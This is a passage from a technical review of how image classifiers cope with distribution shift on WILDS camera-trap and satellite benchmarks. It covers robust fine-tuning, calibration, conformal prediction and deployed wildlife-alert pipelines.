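Fine-tuning can make a pretrained model less accurate on out-of-distribution data. Before fine-tuning, a medium-sized CLIP network, ViT-B/16, has an accuracy of 68.3% on ImageNet photographs and averages 59.4% on several altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports that ordinary fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy to 81.3% but lowers its average on the other versions to 54.1%. Researchers have proposed several ways to get the in-distribution gain without the out-of-distribution loss.

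One method is to train only the final layer first, which is called linear probing, and then fine-tune the whole network. In ordinary fine-tuning, a new final layer starts with random weights and makes large errors. Correcting these errors changes the features to suit the training images, while the network's response to other kinds of image stays the same or changes haphazardly. If the final layer is already good, the errors are smaller and the features need to change less.

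Another is to average the weights of the fine-tuned model, *θ*<sub>1</sub>, with those of the original, *θ*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With *α* between 0 and 1, the resulting network can keep much of what fine-tuning added and recover some of the original model's robustness. It takes no longer to run than either of the two, because it is a single network.

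A developer can also fine-tune the same pretrained model several times with different settings and average the resulting weights to make a "model soup". Averaging works because models that start from the same pretrained weights tend to stay close enough for their average to be a good model too, and some of their errors cancel out.

Finally, a developer can fine-tune CLIP with the same objective that its makers used for pretraining. Each class name becomes a caption, and training matches every image in a batch to its own caption. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, *N* is the size of the batch and *T* is a scaling constant, then the loss is

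$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/T)}$$

plus the same expression with images and captions exchanged. This method, FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), trains both encoders and needs no new final layer.

Averaging with the original model makes sense when the original already does well on the new data, which is true on ImageNet but not on the two WILDS tasks. On iWildCam, CLIP's zero-shot macro F1 at new cameras is only 12.1, and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 45.4, so there is little robustness to preserve. L2-SP, which keeps the model close to the original by penalizing the distance between their weights, lowered the large model's OOD macro F1 from 45.4 to 35.2 and its FMoW accuracy from 66.3% to 60.4%. Model soups avoid this problem because they average only fine-tuned models.

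Of seven alternatives to ordinary fine-tuning of the large CLIP model, FLYP had the best OOD score on iWildCam, 46.0, only 0.6 points above ordinary fine-tuning. The best alternative on FMoW scored 67.3%, a gain of 1.0 point. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so either gain could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues had reached a similar score on iWildCam, 45.5, by using pasted backgrounds with a large CLIP model.

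### Function-space regularisation

The method that *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* itself proposes keeps the fine-tuned model's answers close to the original's, and leaves the weights free to change. It adds two penalties to the ordinary loss *L*:

$$L + \frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert f(\tilde{x}_i)-f_0(\tilde{x}_i)\rvert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

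*f* is the model during fine-tuning, *f*<sub>0</sub> is the original CLIP, and *x̃*<sub>i</sub> is a randomly altered copy of training image *x*<sub>i</sub>, which stands in for an image from a new source. The alignment penalty, with weight *λ*<sub>1</sub>, grows when the predictions of *f* and *f*<sub>0</sub> differ on altered images. The consistency penalty, with weight *λ*<sub>2</sub>, grows when the predictions of *f* differ between an image and its altered copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

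| CLIP network | iWildCam macro F1, OOD: ordinary fine-tuning | With both penalties | FMoW accuracy, OOD: ordinary fine-tuning | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20.4 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 22.3 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

On FMoW, the method gains one to two points with every network. On iWildCam, it gains 12 to 17 points with the three smaller networks and loses two points with the largest.

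The large gains on iWildCam probably come more from a weak point of comparison than from the method. With ordinary fine-tuning from ImageNet, Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 31.0 OOD and 47.0 ID in 2021, about twice the 15.4 and 23.1 in the table for CLIP's ResNet-50. Ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller networks seems to have gone badly in this study, perhaps because of unsuitable settings, which left any method a lot of room to improve on it. Even with both penalties, CLIP's ResNet-50 stays below the 2021 baseline.

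An experiment that applied one penalty at a time also casts doubt on the explanation. With ViT-B/16, accuracy at iWildCam's new cameras was 64.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, 75.7% with only the alignment penalty and 77.0% with only the consistency penalty. The consistency penalty does not use the original CLIP, so most of the gain can be had without preserving anything from the pretrained model, and may come simply from training on altered images.

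### Using the location of a satellite image

*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* reports the largest recent gain on FMoW. The method gives the model each image's latitude and longitude as well as its pixels. A region label such as "Africa" doesn't distinguish Algeria from Ethiopia, and it separates Morocco completely from Spain. With coordinates, the model can treat similar places alike even when they are in different regions.

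The most successful version has a separate final classifier *h*<sub>j</sub> for each domain *j*, and mixes their answers according to where the image was taken:

$$f(x,\text{location}) = \sum_j \beta_j(\text{location})\; h_j\big(g(x)\big)$$

Here *g* is a CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder, and *β*<sub>j</sub> is a learned measure of how closely the location is related to domain *j*, computed from GeoCLIP's encoding of the location. During training, the model also predicts the image's region from this encoding, which encourages the encoding to reflect the regions. The extra parts add about one million parameters to the existing 428 million.

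The table gives accuracy on the official OOD test, averaged over three runs. D<sup>3</sup>G, an earlier method, also mixes separate classifiers, but it uses region labels instead of coordinates.

| Method, with the same CLIP network | Average | Worst region | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 |
| IRM | 64.7% | 48.4% | 16.3 |
| CORAL | 65.3% | 49.4% | 15.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.0% | 50.0% | 15.0 |
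| D<sup>3</sup>G | 66.9% | 50.4% | 16.5 |
| Location code added to the image features | 66.0% | 52.8% | 13.2 |
| Classifiers mixed by location | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 |

This method raised worst-region accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.5. It specifically helps the region with the lowest accuracy, whereas CLIP had raised accuracy in every region. The highest worst-region accuracy on the WILDS leaderboard on 14 November 2025 was 51.8%, four points below this method's.

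CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all beat ERM in the worst region here, although they trailed it in 2021. They gain between 0.8 and 2.4 points, with standard errors of about one point for each method, and each loses about two points of average accuracy. This is weak evidence that a better network made these methods somewhat more useful.

Several checks suggest that location information helps. Replacing the coordinates with region labels lowered worst-region accuracy from 55.8% to 51.7%, and removing the extra task of predicting the region lowered it to about 54%. A simple location encoding without pretraining reached 53.1%.

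One suggested cause of the fall in accuracy in Africa is the region's different mix of land uses. A variant of the method corrects for this by learning how likely each category is at each location and multiplying the image model's scores by that likelihood, but it reached only 50.9%. Changing how the model processes images from a given place improved accuracy much more than adjusting its scores for the land uses likely there. However, the model had few early African images from which to learn the mix of land uses, so a correction based on better information might have gained more.

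Two things complicate comparing 55.8% with the leaderboard. Many methods classify the image alone, while this one also needs coordinates at test time. Satellite images normally come with coordinates, so the requirement is realistic, but some of the advantage comes from this extra information rather than better training. The paper also reports results for eight versions of its method, with worst-region accuracies from 49.1% to 55.8%, and no single version was best on all four of its datasets. Choosing the best of the eight by test score makes the result look slightly better than it would on new images.

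The official test also favours methods that use coordinates, because almost every country in it appears in training. Encoded location can help a model interpret a Nigerian image partly because the model has trained on other images from Nigeria or nearby. The score therefore doesn't measure how much coordinates would help in a country with no labelled images.

Better labels would still help more. In the experiments for the second release of WILDS, a much smaller network that wasn't given coordinates reached 58.7% when trained with true labels for the extra images from the test years.

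### LADDER

*Chaos Is a LADDER* is based on the idea that an unfamiliar camera probably resembles some training cameras more than others. A camera in cloud forest, for example, may need a classifier like that of another forest camera. The paper's method, LADDER, trains one encoder to capture an image's content, which identifies the animal, and another to capture its style, which identifies the source. It then trains a separate classifier for each training domain.

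To handle a new domain, LADDER collects unlabelled images from it and measures the distance *d*<sub>e</sub> between their styles and those of each training domain *e*, using a form of optimal transport. It keeps the *K* nearest domains and averages their classifiers' outputs with the weights

$$w_e = \frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

where *τ* controls how strongly the nearest domains dominate. With *τ* = 0.5 and distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the weights are about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. Nothing in the network changes at this stage except the weights of the average.

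| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM in 2021, official training set | 53.0 | 32.3 | 71.6 | 31.0 |
| ERM in the LADDER study | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On iWildCam, the study trained on 64 camera locations, about a quarter of the official 243, so its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's. LADDER also uses the camera numbers to group the test photos, and it processes all of a camera's unlabelled photos before classifying any of them. A project that collects a month of photos on a memory card could do the same, but this is closer to domain adaptation than to the pure domain generalisation that the official baselines attempt.

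Within these rules, weighting the cameras by similarity helps with common classes. Accuracy was 19 points higher than with ERM and 17 points higher than with equal weights, but macro F1, the official score, was nearly the same as with ERM. A classifier trained on a single camera has seen only a few species, which may explain why averaging such classifiers does little for rare species. The best macro F1 in the study was 14.7, from ARM-CML, an earlier method that gives the classifier an averaged summary of the new camera's photos.

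On FMoW, LADDER treats each of the 11 training years as a domain. Its average accuracy was 3.5 points above ERM's, but equal weights already gave 3.0 of those points, so most of the benefit comes from how the encoders and classifiers were trained rather than from finding similar years. The gain of 0.8 points in the worst region is within the variation between runs. Both scores are below those of the 2021 baseline, which used a different network.

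### Whether the test images were new to the model

WILDS keeps the test cameras out of its labelled training photos, but a pretrained model may still have been trained on images from those cameras. The WCS photos and the Functional Map of the World are both public. OpenAI has not published the list of images it used to train CLIP, so outsiders can't search it for test images as they could with ImageNet. The objection that Koh and colleagues raised to MegaDetector's unpublished training photos applies to CLIP as well.

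The effect of an overlap between the pretraining data and the test set would depend on which photos and captions the model was trained on. Training on a test photo with a caption that named the species would be close to giving the model the answer. Training on the photo without a useful caption, or on other photos from the same camera, might only make the background familiar. Training on ordinary web photos of ocelots doesn't compromise the test, because learning from such photos is the normal benefit of pretraining.

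CLIP's zero-shot scores suggest that it did not memorise answers on a wide scale. Its macro F1 on iWildCam was 12.1, and a model that had learned the test photos with their species names should do much better. On FMoW, its zero-shot accuracy was slightly over 28%. Its accuracy on sets of images it might have seen was no higher than such a general model could plausibly reach. These scores can't rule out that CLIP saw some of the images without informative captions.

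Pretraining a network with SwAV on 173,208 unlabelled satellite images from the test years raised worst-region accuracy by only 1.5 points. Fine-tuned CLIP was about 15 points better in the worst region than the 2021 baseline. Exposure to unlabelled images from those years therefore seems too weak an effect to explain most of CLIP's gain, although CLIP learns differently and might benefit more from them.

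Overlap with the test data is a greater concern for models pretrained on wildlife or satellite collections. BioCLIP 2, for instance, was trained on labelled images that included camera-trap records. If such a collection contains photos from the test cameras labelled with their species, the model's "OOD" score partly measures ID performance.

For a pretrained model, an OOD score on these tasks measures how well it does on cameras or years absent from its labelled fine-tuning data. The score is still useful to a project with new cameras if the test images were as new to the model as the project's own photos will be. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* asks developers to state which unlabelled data they used, but developers who use CLIP can't fully do so. A project can avoid this problem by testing the model on photos that its own cameras took after the model's release.

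## Whether a model's confidence reveals its errors under shift

Even the best models make many errors at new cameras and in later years. A classifier gives every class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the label it returns. The errors do less harm if confidence falls along with accuracy, because a project can accept the confident labels and send the rest of the photos to a biologist.

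### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, give the example that about 60% of the predictions with a confidence of 60% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort *N* images into *M* bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

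$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of images in bin *m*. The following numbers are invented.

| Cameras | Photos | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Mismatch in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 600 | 95% | 570 | 95% | 0 |
| Familiar | 400 | 60% | 240 | 60% | 0 |
| New | 500 | 95% | 400 | 80% | 15 |
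| New | 500 | 60% | 250 | 50% | 10 |

The ECE is zero at the familiar cameras and 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5 points at the new ones. Accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, but average confidence falls only from 81% to 77.5%. A biologist who checked only the low-confidence photos would miss 30 errors at the familiar cameras and 100 at the new ones.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore also uses a signed version, which leaves out the absolute value. The signed version reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. In the example, it is −12.5 points. Across models tested on six WILDS datasets, including iWildCam and FMoW, the signed and ordinary errors usually had almost the same size, so most models were either overconfident on nearly all their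 predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. About 34% of iWildCam photos are empty, so a model that labelled every photo "empty" with 34% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on the whole dataset. ECE also weights every photo equally, so a model can have a low ECE while being badly overconfident about rare species.

### Reducing overconfidence

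The standard correction is temperature scaling. Before a network calculates probabilities, it gives each class *k* a raw score *z*<sub>k</sub>. Temperature scaling divides all these scores by one number *T*:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With two classes whose scores differ by 3, the confidence is 95% at *T* = 1 and 82% at *T* = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose *T* using labelled data, normally from familiar sources. In the invented example, they would choose *T* = 1 because the model is already calibrated at the familiar cameras. The model would then remain overconfident at the new ones.

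*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes blending the outputs of two calibrators that represent opposite extremes. With a ResNet-50 on iWildCam's out-of-distribution test set, the method lowered the expected calibration error of temperature scaling by only 0.9 percentage points.

Another approach, the deep ensemble, averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Their predictions tend to match on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. If three networks each give 90% to a different species, no species can average much above a third. Seligmann and colleagues combined ensembles with methods that represent uncertainty about each network's weights. This generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin, although ensembles had problems when the team fine-tuned large language models.

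Calibration can also serve as a training goal. Suppose a network labels photos that contain a fallen log as "deer" with 80% confidence, and is right 95% of the time at one camera and 65% at another. Its confidence matches its average accuracy across the two cameras, but not its accuracy at either one. Penalizing calibration error within each domain, here each camera, discourages the network from using the log. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) tests such a penalty, called CLOvE, on FMoW. The penalty raised worst-region accuracy by more than 10 points over the original model and by 7 points over the strongest alternative. The paper calls the worst region "unseen", but the official training set includes all five regions, so the result may not be comparable with official scores.

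Zhang, Xu and their team remove fine detail from some training images, using the same mathematics as JPEG compression. They argue that distribution shifts mostly alter fine texture, which networks use as a shortcut. Filtering alone can make a model underconfident on familiar data, so each training step leaves out any part of the weight update that would worsen calibration on that data. The method cut one measure of calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17, the WILDS tumour task. It may work less well on camera-trap images, because misleading backgrounds can consist of large shapes, such as tree trunks, that the filter leaves in place.

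### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label with a confidence. The set should contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the target coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works in three steps.

1. The developer takes *n* labelled images that the model has not trained on. Each gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means that the model did badly.
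2. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold *q*.
3. For a new image, the program returns every label with a score of at most *q*, which means every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 300 calibration images, *q* is the 271st smallest score. If *q* is 0.95, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 5%. If the model assigns a photo probabilities of 70% for ocelot, 20% for gray fox, 6% for empty and under 5% for any other label, the set is "ocelot, gray fox, empty".

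The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The score of its correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the first 271 is 271/301, just over 90%. This is true however bad the model is, though a bad model will need large prediction sets.

The argument requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. Images from different cameras or regions generally are not exchangeable. Coverage at a new camera is the share of its photos whose correct label has a score of at most *q*, and this share is no longer guaranteed to be 90%.

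Even if a model's probabilities are calibrated, a confidence threshold chosen at other cameras will exclude the correct species more often at a new camera where the model is less confident. This is because the model spreads its probability over more species there.

### Restoring coverage at new cameras

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured this loss on iWildCam and tried to correct it with unlabelled photos. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and used 300 labelled photos for calibration, 300 unlabelled photos from the test cameras, and 10,000 other photos for testing. The table gives averages over ten runs with a target of 90%.

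| How they set the threshold | Coverage | Labels per set, out of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos from other cameras, uncorrected | 79.6% | 24.4 |
| Reweighted, using the lowest and highest scores | 85.2% | 37.5 |
| Reweighted, using randomly drawn labels | 88.2% | 46.2 |
| Labelled photos from the test cameras | 90.0% | 51.6 |

Without correction, the prediction sets miss the right label about twice as often as they should. Correia and Louizos describe the shift as the difference between the validation and test cameras, so the calibration cameras were apparently new to the model too. Calibrating on unfamiliar cameras therefore doesn't protect a project if its own cameras differ from them.

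Their method gives each calibration photo a weight, so that the weighted scores resemble those at the test cameras. Let *F*<sub>cal</sub>(*s*) and *F*<sub>test</sub>(*s*) be the share of photos in each group whose correct label has a score of at most *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the density of the calibration scores. The average error in coverage, over all possible targets, is at most

$$\int p(s)\,\bigl|F_{\text{cal}}(s)-F_{\text{test}}(s)\bigr|\,ds$$

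Without the factor *p*(*s*), the integral is the area between the two curves, which equals the optimal-transport distance between the two sets of scores.

The test curve is unknown because the test photos have no labels, but the model gives every possible label a score. Correia and Louizos use these scores to construct an optimistic curve and a pessimistic one. For the optimistic curve, they draw a label for each photo from the model's probabilities, as if these were exactly right. For the pessimistic one, they draw any of the 182 labels with equal chance. The true curve usually lies between the two, and the program adjusts the weights to make the resulting bound as small as possible. A simpler version uses each photo's lowest and highest scores.

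On iWildCam, this reduced the average error in coverage from 13.2 to 7.3 points. A version based on the optimal-transport distance itself reduced it only to 12.5, so the factor *p*(*s*) matters a great deal. In a separate test with 300 labelled photos, using 30 unlabelled photos worked almost as well as using 300. With only 30 labelled photos, the method made little difference. It can also make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so Correia and Louizos advise checking for shift first.

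Better coverage requires larger sets. Even with labelled photos from the test cameras, sets need an average of 52 labels to reach 90% coverage, which is too many to identify an animal. A stronger model should need far fewer. Set size matters less to a team that only wants to discard empty photos, because it can check only whether the set contains "empty".

### Coverage across regions

Two studies from 2026 apply conformal prediction to regions of the world in Functional Map of the World. The first, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026), calibrated a threshold on one region at a time and tested it on the others. Coverage often fell below the target. Thresholds from Europe and the Americas, which supply most of the images, did especially badly in the worst region. Yang and Jin suggest that the model learns data-rich regions well, so thresholds calibrated there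 give prediction sets that are too small elsewhere. They found a larger effect in PovertyMap, the WILDS task on wealth in African villages, where calibrating on only urban or only rural places gave coverage as low as about 60%.

Their remedy starts by building a separate set for each region and returning the union. Whichever region an image comes from, the union contains that region's own set, so coverage is at least 90% in every region. It is then at least 90% for any mixture of them. If *c*<sub>k</sub> is the coverage in region *k* and *q*<sub>k</sub> its share of the test images, then

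$$\sum_k q_k\,c_k \;\ge\; 0.9\sum_k q_k \;=\; 0.9$$

The user doesn't need to know which region an image comes from. A plain union of the regions' prediction sets can be very large, so Yang and Jin also train a shared score that combines the regions' classifiers and makes the sets overlap more. On the satellite images, coverage in the worst region stayed close to 90%, and the sets were smaller than some sets calibrated on a single region.

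This guarantee applies to subpopulation shift but not to domain generalisation, because a new camera or a later year has no calibration data, so coverage there may take any value.

Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, choose one region for each image instead of combining them all. They reduce every image to 16 numbers and add a little random noise to those of the test image. They then pick the region with the most similar training images and use its classifier. Calibration images that resemble the test image count most towards the threshold, with weights

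$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\tilde{x}\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x̃* are the numbers for calibration image *i* and the altered test image, and *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. This works if images that look alike have the same probabilities of each land use in every region. That is doubtful if, say, a long metal-roofed building is usually a barn in one region and a factory in another.

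Over 50 repetitions, average coverage was 88.6% against a target of 90%, and the median prediction set contained about seven of the 62 labels. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and lower in Asia and Europe. Koh and colleagues' standard model also did worst in Europe and Asia on the official ID test. Africa was not a weak region in either test, and both used training and test images from the same period.

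A set of seven labels is too vague to put on a map, but it can speed up manual labelling by narrowing the options from 62. About one set in nine lacks the correct label, though, and the labels in a set don't show whether it is one of these. Set size also helps to decide which images need checking, since the sets grew in the harder regions. However, the 88.6% is an average over sets of all sizes. Sets with a single label could be right less often, so a user who plans to accept them automatically would need to measure their accuracy separately.

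Both studies used only images from 2016 and made their own splits, so their results are not comparable with official FMoW-WILDS scores. Yang and Jin count 140,459 images for that year, more than six times as many as in the official OOD test set. The models were also trained on 2016 images, so neither study tests the shift from images taken before 2013 to those from 2016 and 2017. Most sites in the original dataset appear in several images, so a random split may put the same building in both the training and test sets. Coverage on the official OOD test set could be considerably lower, especially in Africa.

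### Estimating accuracy without labels

A project can also use confidence to estimate its model's accuracy at a new site before anyone labels photos there. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but in the invented example this is 77.5%, while the true accuracy is 65%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. They choose a confidence *t* such that the share of familiar images above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The estimate for the new site is the share of its unlabelled images above the same threshold:

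$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{ID}}(\text{confidence}>t)=\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{OOD}}=\Pr\nolimits_{\text{OOD}}(\text{confidence}>t)$$

A model's confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled photos from new cameras. Suppose the model classifies 800 of 1,000 labelled photos from familiar cameras correctly, and its confidence is above 55% for 800 of the 1,000. If its confidence is above 55% for 620 of 1,000 unlabelled photos from new cameras, its estimated accuracy on those photos is 62%. In tests on WILDS, ImageNet and other datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

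The threshold *t* corrects for overconfidence that is equally strong at old and new cameras, because *t* is higher when the model is overconfident. It doesn't correct for overconfidence that grows under the shift, so if accuracy falls at a new camera while confidence stays the same, the method predicts no fall.

Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022 to use agreement between models to estimate how OOD accuracy varies with ID accuracy. They observed that where this relationship is linear, the rate at which two models give the same answer tends to follow nearly the same line. Counting agreements requires no labels, so a project can find the line from unlabelled photos.

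Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of familiar images and 72.2% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 87.5%. After a probit transform of these percentages, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero. If accuracy follows the same line, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar images should have about 81.5% accuracy on new ones.

This should suit FMoW better than iWildCam, where the trend is looser. It can fail badly if the models share a mistake. For example, if several networks take the same kind of background as a sign of deer, they will agree at a new camera and all be wrong. Both methods estimate accuracy, which on iWildCam is a poor measure of performance on rare species.

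No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every possible shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, identifying a model's accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible model. For example, long metal-roofed buildings in two countries might look identical from above but be factories in one and barns in the other. A model that labels them all "factory" is right in the first country and wrong in the second, yet the images, its confidence and its agreement with other models are the same in both. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels, though a fairly small number may be enough. Labelling 400 randomly chosen photos, each from a different burst, gives an accuracy estimate with a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points.

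## What the scores say about systems in use

WILDS scores a model's answers to single images. A conservation project usually runs its classifier between an animal detector and a biologist's review. The project may not need a label for every photo if its goal is to estimate how much of a forest jaguars use, or to get a warning when an elephant approaches a well. Satellite users can also combine several images of a place and simplify a map's categories before relying on the map.

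### How camera-trap projects process their photos

Many projects start with MegaDetector, which draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles but doesn't identify species. They discard the photos in which it finds no animal, then crop the animals from the rest and send the crops to a species classifier. This saves work and removes most of the background. In Beery and colleagues' tests, cropping halved the increase in errors from familiar to new locations.

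MegaDetector can greatly reduce the number of photos that people have to label. *Multi-Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use* (2025) started with 1,726,954 photos and used MegaDetector to remove those without animals and those with people or vehicles, which left 186,861 (11%). Volunteers then labeled the species in the remaining photos. In a sample that an expert also checked, they correctly identified at least 97.3% of the photos of each species of interest. This figure doesn't account for animals that MegaDetector missed, because the volunteers never saw those photos.

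Google's SpeciesNet automates more of the work. As Fergus describes in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), it combines MegaDetector with a classifier trained on over 65 million images, with more than 2,000 labels. SpeciesNet rules out species that don't live in the country where the photo was taken. If it is unsure of the species, it returns a genus, a family or just "animal".

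Projects can also assign a single label to each burst of photos, which reduced errors in Beery and colleagues' tests too. They can then send photos with doubtful labels to a biologist.

| In iWildCam-WILDS | In many projects | The official score is |
|---|---|---|
| The standard model sees the whole photo, reduced in size | A detector crops the photo to the animal | too low |
| The standard model judges each photo separately | The whole burst counts | too low |
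| Every camera has the same 182 labels | The list contains only local species | too low |
| The model must name a class for every photo | A person checks the doubtful ones | too low |
| The test cameras supply no labelled photos | A long-running site collects some | too low |
| Every test species appears in training | New or very rare species turn up | too high |
| The test cameras belong to the same projects as the training cameras | The nearest labelled photos may come from another region | too high |

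No single correction to an official score can predict how well a working pipeline will perform, because these effects vary between projects. A model would probably do much better than its official score in a savanna park with a short species list, but could do worse in a forest far from any labelled photos. A model restricted to a short list also can't identify a species that has just moved into the area.

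### A test of systems for field alerts

Fergus compared four complete systems that a ranger team in Africa might use to get alerts about particular species. The first combines MegaDetector with a classifier trained on 52,292 images of 33 African animals or groups. Two others, YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, were trained on the same regional data but find and name animals in a single step. The fourth is SpeciesNet. The test photos came from public datasets from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, and none of the regional training images came from those datasets.

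| System | Photos in which it found an animal | Photos in which it named the right species |
|---|---|---|
| MegaDetector with regional classifier | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% |

The first column covers all 31,131 test photos, and the second covers the 27,678 whose labels allowed an exact species match. The regional system's margin of error is only 0.7 points, even after accounting for the similarity of photos from the same camera. Training data alone can't explain the regional system's lead over the YOLO models. The YOLO models missed the animal in about a quarter of the photos, and when they found one, they named it correctly 72% of the time.

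SpeciesNet's low score has a different cause. It named a species in only 57% of the photos, but was right 93.6% of the time when it did. In another 31.7% of the photos, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counts these answers as errors because they wouldn't trigger an alert for buffalo. For a biologist sorting photos, they are much less harmful than a wrong species, although a label as broad as "animal" is hardly informative.

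The regional system's 90.1% is far higher than any accuracy on iWildCam's new cameras, but its test was easier in several ways. Every photo showed a species that the model had trained on. None were empty, so the test doesn't measure how often moving grass would cause a false alert. Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how much some mistakes would matter. For example, the system labelled 76 photos of aardvarks as giant pangolins, a heavily poached species that was absent from the test data.

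An alert system can also fail before the classifier gets a usable photo. An early version of Fergus's software opened a photo one second after a 40-second upload began. It found no animal in the incomplete file and sent no alert. The current version waits for the complete file, and in bench tests it sent alerts about six seconds after an upload finished.

The best model in a comparison may also not be the one in use. Two sites in Kenya run this software with YOLO26x. At one, an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well the local community shares. Fergus suggests both sites consider switching to the two-step system.

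### One camera over many months

In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) question the emphasis on new cameras and argue that ecologists mainly need a model to stay reliable at one site as the seasons, vegetation and animals change. To test this, they built StreamTrap, a benchmark with 546 cameras from 17 public datasets. Each camera has more than 1,000 usable photos spanning at least six months.

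They divide each camera's photos into 30-day periods, joining periods that have fewer than 200 photos. At each step, a model may train on labelled photos from every period so far, and its test comes from the next one. MegaDetector first crops the photos, with some background left around the animal. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages recall over the *C* species in the test:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{recall}_c$$

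All the models start from BioCLIP 2, which was trained on labelled images from across the tree of life and can recognise more than 800,000 species. Without any training on a site's own photos, it scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. It averaged 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. People running a camera-trap project can't tell from this average whether the model will work well at their own camera. The official iWildCam score has the same limitation, because it pools 48 cameras.

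The obvious remedy is to train the model further on the site's own photos. Jeon and colleagues compared several ways of doing this at 20 cameras, which they chose to cover a wide range of initial scores.

| Model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without site training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all past periods | 53.2% |
| A better recipe, on all past periods | 82.2% |
| The better recipe, on all periods including future ones | 90.4% |

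Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at all 20 cameras. At one, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The method in the last row can't be used in practice because it needs labels from future months, but its score shows how much room for improvement remains.

#### Why updating fails and what helps

Jeon and colleagues blame scarce, unbalanced data and changes between periods. At a typical camera, the two most common species supply about 71% of the photos. They have about 4,500 photos between them, while the two rarest have about 49. Some species don't appear for months, so a model trained on earlier photos may have learned not to predict them.

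To measure how much the mix of species changes, they add up the differences in each species' share between one period and the next, then average over all *n* − 1 pairs of neighbouring periods:

$$D_j=\sum_c\lvert s_{c,j+1}-s_{c,j}\rvert, \qquad \text{average change}=\frac{D_1+D_2+\dots+D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

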